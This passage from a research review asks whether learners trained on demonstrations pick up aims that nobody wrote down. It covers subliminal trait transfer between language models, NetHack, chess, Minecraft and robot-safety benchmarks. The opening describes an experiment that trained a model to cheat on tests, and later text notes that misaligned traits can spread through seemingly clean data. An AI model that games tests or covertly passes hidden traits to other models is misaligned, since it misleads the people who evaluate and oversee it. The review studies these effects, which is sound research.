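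*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes the training and test problems as identically distributed. In an exchange below it, a reader pointed out that the answers were not identically distributed, because the team filtered cheating out of the training data but not the test data. Engineers normally use filters this way, so the mismatch would also arise in practice.

The filter checked the finished function, much as a success checker checks where the cup ends up, and ignored the text where the teacher's instruction was most visible. The experiment is therefore good evidence that approving the outcome of a demonstration doesn't make the rest of it harmless, but weaker evidence that an aim can pass through data with no readable trace of it. The team thinks this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat on tests today.

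### Preferences carried by number sequences

Other experiments also remove the readable traces. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. They gave a teacher model a system prompt telling it to love cats or another animal, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the remaining replies, without the system prompt, then named that animal as its favourite more often.

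In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) repeated the procedure with 100,000 number sequences per teacher. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named a cat in 42% of their answers, compared with 8% for the original model.

Cloud's team explained the effect by the network that teacher and student share. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the argument in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, and a simplified version takes only a few lines. Suppose the student has weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, the two networks' outputs differ by about Jδ, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change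 by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between this change and δ is

δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η|Jδ|²

This overlap can't be negative, so the step moves the student in the teacher's direction whenever the trait has any effect on the output, even if the output is a list of numbers. The argument holds only if both networks start from the same weights. Otherwise their matrices J differ, and the overlap could have either sign.

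The argument applies to a teacher that acquired its trait through training. If the trait comes from a system prompt instead, the teacher has the same weights as the student, so δ is zero and the argument doesn't explain what the student learns.

### The dispute over the cause

Two papers from June 2026 explained the effect differently. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced it to a single direction in the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it uses to represent text. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed one by subtracting the teacher's average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under the trait prompt.

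When they then removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students hardly acquired the trait, even though the teacher still had the prompt. Students did acquire the trait from a teacher given the vector instead of the prompt. Fine-tuning had also shifted the students' own activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait behaviour. The vector also predicted failures to pass on a preference. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding it to the original model did not change the model's stated preference, and students of those teachers did not acquire the preference either.

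Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, blamed the method of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights W₀ alone and trains a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are narrow matrices, the rank r sets how many independent directions the addition can have, and α sets its size. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. When they trained all the weights instead, the transfer disappeared.

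The transfer was also sensitive to the wording of the system prompt. A Qwen model was fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher model that had a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under the same prompt, but in only 0.9% under Qwen's default prompt, which calls the model Qwen. The student had tied the preference to a few words in its prompt, which is a shortcut in the ordinary sense, and a test that used a different prompt could easily miss the trait.

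The two accounts are partly compatible. Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer when they trained all the weights, which they attributed to the student learning the vector too weakly. They further concluded that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser, a training algorithm that scales each weight's updates separately.

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues reported counterexamples to the strictest claims on both sides. A preference passed between copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model, when the researchers trained all the model's weights with plain gradient descent. A preference also passed between different models. The researchers compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference.

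| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, models of different design | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. Transfer doesn't require the student and teacher to share a model, but the gain is much larger when they do. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that the students also got worse at modelling ordinary language.

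Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's sequences, then built new sequences by drawing numbers independently at those frequencies. These sequences kept 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5–36% in OLMo. A teacher that prefers dogs evidently uses some numbers more than others, and a student that copies those frequencies can acquire some of the preference. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the relative importance of frequency and order seems to vary by model.

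The effect also varies between models. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the central finding but found essentially no effect in Ministral and a larger one in Qwen than in Gemma. The evidence now supports a real effect whose strength depends on the trait, the model and the training settings. A steering vector explains much of the effect in the models that Blank and colleagues studied, though they say it doesn't explain all of it. Given the Pythia result, calling the effect purely an artefact of LoRA is too strong.

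### Whether the student acquires the aim

Most of these experiments can't show whether a student learned the teacher's attitude towards cats or only to name cats. Amjith and colleagues therefore also trained three students on numbers from a teacher told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of the cat-loving teacher. When asked which animal they hated, two of the three almost never named a cat, while the third did so 60% of the time. These students thus learned to name cats, mostly without learning the teacher's hatred of them.

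The attitude did pass from teacher to student in another case. Students of a teacher that loved the colour crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it. The corresponding figures for owls were 9% and 0%.

A student model can pick up its teacher's preference imprecisely. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed a student's probability of naming each of 30 related answers. In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher favoured. A teacher told that its favourite colour was emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Preferences for similar animals also tended to rise together, as did preferences for nearby cities.

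These findings bear on whether a hidden objective passes to a student intact. An instruction to minimise delivery time could make a student more inclined to mention time, to hurry or to do something related, and the experiments don't provide a general rule for predicting which. Cloud's team reported that misaligned behaviour can also pass subliminally, but most of the detailed work on mechanisms concerns preferences for animals, colours and similar things, which are simpler than an aim such as cheating.

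The teacher's behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what the student will learn. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned teachers on documents that said bears were people's favourite animal. When the statements about bears came at the beginning of each document instead of the end, the teachers were about as biased, but their students picked up much less of the preference. In these experiments the students wrote the text, and the teachers supplied probabilities for each next token.

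The data can also contain an aim that the student does not absorb. Hu, Koyejo and Potts searched for the system prompt under which the original model best predicts a set of number sequences. Their method trains a prompt made of numbers, asks the model to put it into words, and keeps the wordings that fit the data best. Across datasets for four animals, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal, while conventional search methods that tried words directly never did.

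The method also worked on datasets that had left ordinary students unchanged. Some of those students did acquire the trait when the researchers added extra tokens to their system prompt or trained only the part of the network that converts tokens into numbers. For language models, as for robots, written instructions can therefore shape the data even when the learner shows no sign of having absorbed them.

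### Why a planner is different

A robot's planner shares no weights with its learner, so the argument from a shared starting point doesn't apply. The planner also has no activations, so the student has no steering vector to reproduce. Tang and colleagues showed that transfer doesn't need a shared network, but their teachers and students were all language models trained on large collections of text. Two such models may associate numbers with animals in partly similar ways, but a route planner has no such associations.

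A planner's objective also affects only the calculations that include it. If separate code closes the gripper, a rug penalty won't change how it closes, so no student could learn about rugs from the grasp. In a language model, by contrast, an instruction about cats changes the activations that produce every later word, including the digits of an unrelated number.

The more ordinary lesson of the perfect-labels experiment does carry over. Suppose the tea robot's planner minimises distance, and its designer deletes every recording in which the robot crosses the rug. The remaining recordings still come from that planner, so the robot may skim the rug's edge where the rug blocks a shorter path. A learner could copy those narrow margins and sometimes step on the rug. The learner would need no hidden signal, since the planner's objective is visible in the remaining routes.

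Some robot systems are closer to the language experiments than a planner is. When engineers fine-tune a vision-language-action model on its own successful runs, teacher and student begin as the same network, so in theory even a trait with no visible connection to the task could persist through the selected runs. This remains a conjecture, because none of the subliminal learning experiments described here used robot actions. When a coding agent writes a control program instead, its instructions can influence the learner only through what the program does, and a person can read the program.

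### Human-written and model-written demonstrations

Researchers could test whether people would do better than a teacher model by having both answer the same questions and then training identical students on each set of answers. Some studies have tested parts of this comparison. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compared human-written questions with model-written ones, using models to write the answers in both cases. With 300,000 examples in each set, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 6.54 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, after training on the human-written questions and 6.40 after training on a competing set of model-written questions. With about 49,000 examples, the scores were 6.20 and 5.61.

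In some of the paper's comparisons, the same model answered both sets of questions, so the authors attribute the gap to the questions. This fits the earlier point that people can convey their intent by choosing the situations, even when a machine supplies every demonstration. The result doesn't show that people would write better answers, and benchmark scores are a poor measure of unstated preferences.

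*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) fine-tuned models on people's answers about when to make an exception to a rule, and varied how much of each answer the training data included. GPT-4o still departed from human judgment in new scenarios after training on yes-or-no decisions, but came much closer after training on explanations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash improved with either kind of data, and slightly more with the decisions alone. GPT-4o learned something about what people wanted from their written reasons that it did not learn from their decisions alone, much as the student in the perfect-labels experiment seems to have picked up the teacher's focus on passing tests from its reasoning.

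## How well imitators match what people want

Most of the experiments described so far scored learners with a formula or checker that a designer wrote, often the same one that defined the expert's task. Such a score can show how well a learner copied its expert, but not whether it meets a preference that the designer left out. Of the few projects that have used other measures, some compare a program's choices with people's choices, some ask people to judge the result, and one checks for harm separately from success.

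### Scoring a learner with its expert's reward

The simulated walking and running tasks show the problem in its plainest form. Orsini and colleagues scored their learners with the same built-in reward that had trained the experts. They rescaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1:

score = (R_learner − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

Scoring imitators relative to the expert is a reasonable way to compare imitation methods, which was the aim of the study. But it is a circular measure of what people want, because the expert scores 1 by definition, even if its reward omits things people care about.

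Suppose the tea robot's reward is 10 minus the number of steps it takes, and a random robot, which never delivers the tea, earns 0. The planner crosses the rug in 4 steps and earns 6. A learner that goes round the rug in 6 steps earns 4 and scores 4/6, or 0.67, while a learner that crosses it scores 1. If the owner dislikes a crossing as much as 5 extra steps, the crossing is worth only 1 to her and the detour is worth 4. The benchmark then ranks the two learners in the wrong order, and it would give a learner a lower score for copying the owner's detours.

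Success checkers have the same weakness. Kingetsu's script-trained and human-trained policies reached nearly equal success rates after reinforcement learning, but that doesn't show that people would be equally happy with how each did the tasks.

### NetHack: a rule-based bot and 48,454 people

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters. Researchers have very large collections of both scripted and human play. The player has to descend through about 50 randomly generated levels, fetch an amulet, bring it back up and present it to a god (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024, *Playing NetHack with LLMs*). The game also keeps a running score, which researchers commonly use as a reward.

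The scripted player is AutoAscend, a hand-written program that won a NetHack competition in 2021. Its overall plan, as Jeurissen and colleagues describe it, is to stay on the first level until the character reaches experience level 8 and then descend quickly. It also solves box-pushing puzzles, identifies items at altars and dips a long sword into a fountain to obtain Excalibur. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) found eleven main strategies in its code and a controller that picks one at every step using written conditions. AutoAscend's list of priorities settles many of the same trade-offs as a reward formula would, although the program has no single formula.

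*Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) released games played by AutoAscend and games people played on a public server between 2009 and 2020.

| | AutoAscend | People |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 109,545 | 1,511,228 |
| Players | 1 | 48,454 |
| Median score | 5,422 | 836 |
| Mean score | 10,105 | 127,218 |
| Recorded actions | Yes | No |
| Mean score of a cloned policy | 554 | 5.4 |

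AutoAscend's median score is more than six times the human median, because many people played only a few short games. But the best human players are far better than AutoAscend, and the human collection includes about 22,000 wins.

The last row is not a fair comparison, though scripted demonstrations appear about a hundred times more useful in it. The public server saved what appeared on the screen but not the keys people pressed, so the human games can't be cloned directly. Hambro and colleagues trained a separate network to guess each key from two consecutive screens, using games in which a program pressed keys at random. A random player sees very little of NetHack, so the network probably guessed badly in the situations that skilled players reach. The low score for the human games is therefore evidence about the missing keys much more than about the players.

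The same problem affects the experiments that added reinforcement learning on the game's score. Reinforcement learning alone reached 868. Adding imitation of AutoAscend raised the result to 1,282, while adding imitation of the human games, whose keypresses had to be guessed, left it almost unchanged at 884.

Even with better recordings of the human games, the score would measure only part of what the players wanted. Hambro and colleagues point out that people may play for fun or discovery, and can look things up in an online guide that the learner never sees. Some winners had completed the game without wearing armour, as a voluntary challenge. A learner that faithfully imitated one of these players would take risks that make no sense if the aim is a high score.

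The clone of AutoAscend also did badly, with a mean score about one eighteenth of the bot's. Piterbarg and colleagues tested whether it would help to train a network on the bot's strategy as well as its keypresses. They ran AutoAscend again for more than 100,000 games, recorded which strategy produced each keypress, and trained a network to predict the strategy first and the key second. This raised the mean score by 40% over ordinary cloning, while enlarging the network without the strategy labels did not help. The ordinary clone had evidently not learned everything useful about the bot's strategy, even from three billion recorded steps. The new network still scored well below AutoAscend, so the missing strategy information explains only part of the gap.

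### Chess programs that predict people and programs that beat them

Chess avoids the problem of missing actions, since online platforms record every move. Engines such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero are designed to win, and Leela learned by playing against itself. Maia, a family of networks trained on human games, is instead designed to predict the move a person will make.

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues trained nine versions of Maia, each on games between players within one band of 100 rating points. They tested every version on about 500,000 positions per band, excluding opening moves and moves made in a hurry. Maia correctly predicted between 46% and just over 52% of moves, and each version did best on players near the level it was trained on. No version of Stockfish or Leela predicted more than 46%. The gap is widest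 for weak players. At a rating of 1100, Maia predicts more than 50% of moves and Stockfish about 35%, according to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022).

Weakening a chess engine did not make it play more like a person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested 15 versions of Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, although they play far better than those players. A weakened engine's mistakes tend to be different from the ones people make.

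More recent work has used one network design both to predict human moves and to play strongly. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained it on human games to produce Maia-3, which predicted 57.1% of moves on a test, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as currently the most accurate predictor of human moves. The same design, trained on engine self-play, added more than 100 rating points to Leela, which went on to beat Stockfish in tournaments. The source of the games and the training targets, not the design, determined whether the network played like a person or like an engine.

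Predicting what people do is different from doing what they want. *Playing Dumb* (2026) notes that Maia-2's objective is to match human play at a given level, including the mistakes. A player who leaves her queen undefended did not want to lose it. If she wants to know the best move, an engine with a simple written objective will serve her better than a network that predicts her blunders. If she wants a practice partner at her own level, or a tutor who can anticipate her errors, Maia-2 is the better choice and winning is the wrong objective. Her past games look the same in either case, so they don't show which kind of help she wants.

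The accuracy figures are also an imperfect measure of how human a program is. Suppose that in some position half of all players choose move A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A program that always plays A achieves the highest possible accuracy, 50%, but never plays the moves the other half choose. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises move-matching accuracy for missing this variability. A program can even score higher by leaving out human error. If 60% of players find the one good move and the rest scatter across many bad ones, the most accurate predictor always plays the good move.

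### Minecraft tasks judged by people

The BASALT competitions came closer to measuring intent directly. The organisers set four tasks in the video game Minecraft and deliberately provided no reward function. The tasks were finding a cave, making and photographing a waterfall, building an animal pen in a village, and building a house in the village's style. The organisers asked for a "beautiful" waterfall and told players not to harm the village. Entrants received human demonstrations and could use any method, including hand-written code.

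People then watched pairs of videos and chose the player that had done the task better. The organisers converted these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that estimates skill from match results, and rescaled the ratings within each task. A score is therefore relative to the other players that year.

In 2022, 65 paid judges made 3,049 usable comparisons. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report these scores, among others:

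| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Behavioural cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

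The winning team, GoUp, relied heavily on hand-written code. Its agent moved around using a network trained on human play, and found caves, animals and flat ground using image detectors trained on pictures the team had labelled. The team wrote rules for when to switch between stages of a task, and fixed sequences of actions to build the pillars, walls and doors of the house. UniTeam's agent searched the human demonstrations for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the person had done next. The cloning baseline fine-tuned a large network that had already learned to play Minecraft from video.

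GoUp's lead over UniTeam was largest for the waterfall and the house, while UniTeam did better at finding caves. The human judges, who had no reward formula, preferred the agent with the most hand-written construction code to agents that relied on imitation. The most likely reason is that the imitators were less competent. When an agent can't complete a wall, judges can hardly tell whether it has learned the builder's taste.

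*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) also analysed the judges' answers to more specific questions. GoUp made waterfalls at a rate fairly close to the human players' rate, but it was much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. A success checker that only looked for a waterfall would have rated GoUp nearly as good as the human players. This is direct evidence that people notice and prefer qualities that a simple written goal leaves out.

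The 2021 competition gave a more even result. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that KAIROS came first with an average score of 0.67. Its agent combined a navigation policy learned from demonstrations with hand-written subtasks and a hand-written controller. Obsidian came second with 0.61, using only imitation, in the form of inverse reinforcement learning. KAIROS led because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task, while obsidian beat it on the other three. In a separate vote, judges also chose KAIROS as the most human-like entry, so an agent can seem human without learning all of its behaviour from people.

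The third-place team, NotYourRL, tried to learn a reward from human preferences between video clips. It ran short of time and replaced the human judgments with written rules that ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The learned reward predicted the higher-ranked clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but training on it brought no visible improvement, so the team instead submitted the policy it had trained by imitation.

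Milani and colleagues observe that entrants can usually rank high in competitions like this one without following the organisers' intent, so the contest had a version of the problem it was meant to study. In 2022 KAIROS returned with a method that learned from both demonstrations and people's preferences, which was what the organisers had hoped to see. It won a research prize but scored −0.36, slightly below the cloning baseline.

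In BASALT, people gave every demonstration and the scripts controlled agents directly, so it does not compare human demonstrations with scripted ones. Its scores date from 2021 and 2022 and do not show how a current model would do. Its method is the most useful part for this question, because the judges could penalise an agent for something nobody had written down.

### Safety rules separate from the task

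Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers write down more of what people care about and check it automatically. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 200 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, each with safety rules separate from its goal. For example, the robot may have to move a full container without spilling it, or put the lid on before lifting. A monitor tracks the simulator's state and flags any violation, whether or not the robot reaches the goal.

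The benchmark can collect both kinds of demonstrations this comparison needs, either from a motion planner that uses a database of hand-marked grasps or from a person controlling the simulated arm. Both methods use the same scenes and cameras, and the same monitor discards any demonstration that breaks a rule. But Peng and colleagues treat the two as interchangeable and do not compare learners trained on one with learners trained on the other. The 8,000 demonstrations they released appear to come from the planner.

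In their results, fine-tuning only on successful, safe demonstrations raised the share of runs that were both successful and safe from near zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the model. However, 6–21% of the fine-tuned models' successful runs still broke a safety rule. The models had copied the demonstrations imperfectly, and small errors can knock over a neighbouring object even when the demonstrator never did.

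The share of runs without a violation would have been a misleading measure of safety. Before fine-tuning, the models broke no rule in 78–83% of runs, but in at least half of those runs the robot never touched a relevant object. The overall violation rate is the share of runs in which the robot touches a relevant object, multiplied by the violation rate in those runs. For π0.5, this was 41% × 54%, or about 22%, before fine-tuning and 84% × 21%, or about 18%, afterwards. For SmolVLA, a smaller model, the overall rate rose from 17% to 37%, even though the violation rate fell in runs where the robot touched a relevant object.

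Stating the rule in plain English in the instruction, during both training and testing, had mixed effects on safety. Among runs where the robot touched something, the share that were safe rose by 11 to 13 percentage points for all three models tested in tasks where the robot had to close a jar before lifting it. In tasks with stacked objects, that share fell by 7 to 8 points for two models and rose by 2 for the third.

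The monitor avoids one kind of circularity by scoring safety separately from success, but it introduces another by both selecting the demonstrations and grading the learners. A preference missing from its rules is therefore missing from both the demonstrations and the grades. Its thresholds are also generous. It counts a liquid as spilled only when more than 15% has left the container, so a robot that loses a tenth of the tea passes, while a person carrying the tea would usually try to lose none. Comparing how much planner-trained and human-trained learners spill below the threshold would therefore reveal more than comparing how often they pass.

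Peng and colleagues also tested three models on a real arm in four settings that roughly matched the simulation. Across the twelve combinations of model and setting, success rates in simulation and reality were strongly correlated (0.91), but violation rates were almost uncorrelated (0.09). Part of this mismatch may come from the measurement, because an operator scored the real runs by eye and the scenes were not exact copies. Still, the violation rate in simulation is for now a poor guide to how often a real robot will break the rules.

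### What human demonstrations leave out

Human demonstrations are weaker evidence of intent than they may seem, because most demonstrators are doing a job. For BASALT, 20 contractors earned $20 an hour to follow written instructions, which Milani and colleagues reproduce. The instructions set time limits, listed what counted as harming the village, and told builders to spend less than ten minutes on a house and then turn slowly to show all its walls. An inverse reinforcement learning program might infer that people value turning around after building a house, when the contractors were only following instructions. The contractors relied on their own taste where the instructions were vague, as with "beautiful" or "in an appropriate location".

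Some contractors didn't do what the organisers intended. In 67 recordings, a player found a cave but, instead of ending the game, explored it and went to look for others. Several players made a waterfall and stared at it until time ran out. The organisers estimate that such cases make up less than 1% of the data. But the success check for human data can be crude too. This dataset counts a demonstration as successful if the player ended the game themselves, so a player who quit by accident after two seconds would pass.

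The controls also affect what a demonstration can express. Minecraft has no camera, so the organisers treated the moment the player quit as the photograph. On a robot, the input device determines which parts of the movement the operator controls. *ManiGuard* supports two small arms that the operator moves by hand. One has the same joint arrangement as the robot and sets each joint directly. The other sets only the gripper's position and angle, and software calculates the joint positions. With the second device, an operator who wanted to keep the robot's elbow away from someone's head could not show this directly. Peng and colleagues do not measure how either device changes people's movements, so the size of this effect is unknown.

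People also differ from one another. According to *Matilda*, fine-tuning Maia on at least 5,000 of one player's games improves its predictions for that player by 4 to 5 percentage points. Players of the same strength therefore have their own consistent habits, which a model of the average player misses. In BASALT, judges called 28–44% of comparisons a draw, depending on the task. A draw only means that one judge saw no clear winner, so these figures don't measure disagreement between judges.

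Cloning does not resolve such differences. If 70% of the people who demonstrate tea deliveries go round the rug and 30% cross it, a clone trained on all of them will tend to go round 70% of the time in every house. An owner who doesn't want her rug crossed will see it crossed in about three deliveries out of ten, and an owner who doesn't mind will wait for needless detours in about seven.

The person demonstrating is also seldom the person the robot will serve. An operator who has never met the owner knows the owner's wishes only from the written instructions, so the information limit on scripts applies to the operator's recordings too. The operator has general preferences that the owner probably shares, such as keeping hot tea away from people's heads, while a planner has these only if somebody writes them in. But if the instructions don't mention the rug, the recordings can show at most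 what people like the operator usually do about rugs. To learn this owner's preference about the rug, someone has to ask her or watch her carry the tea.
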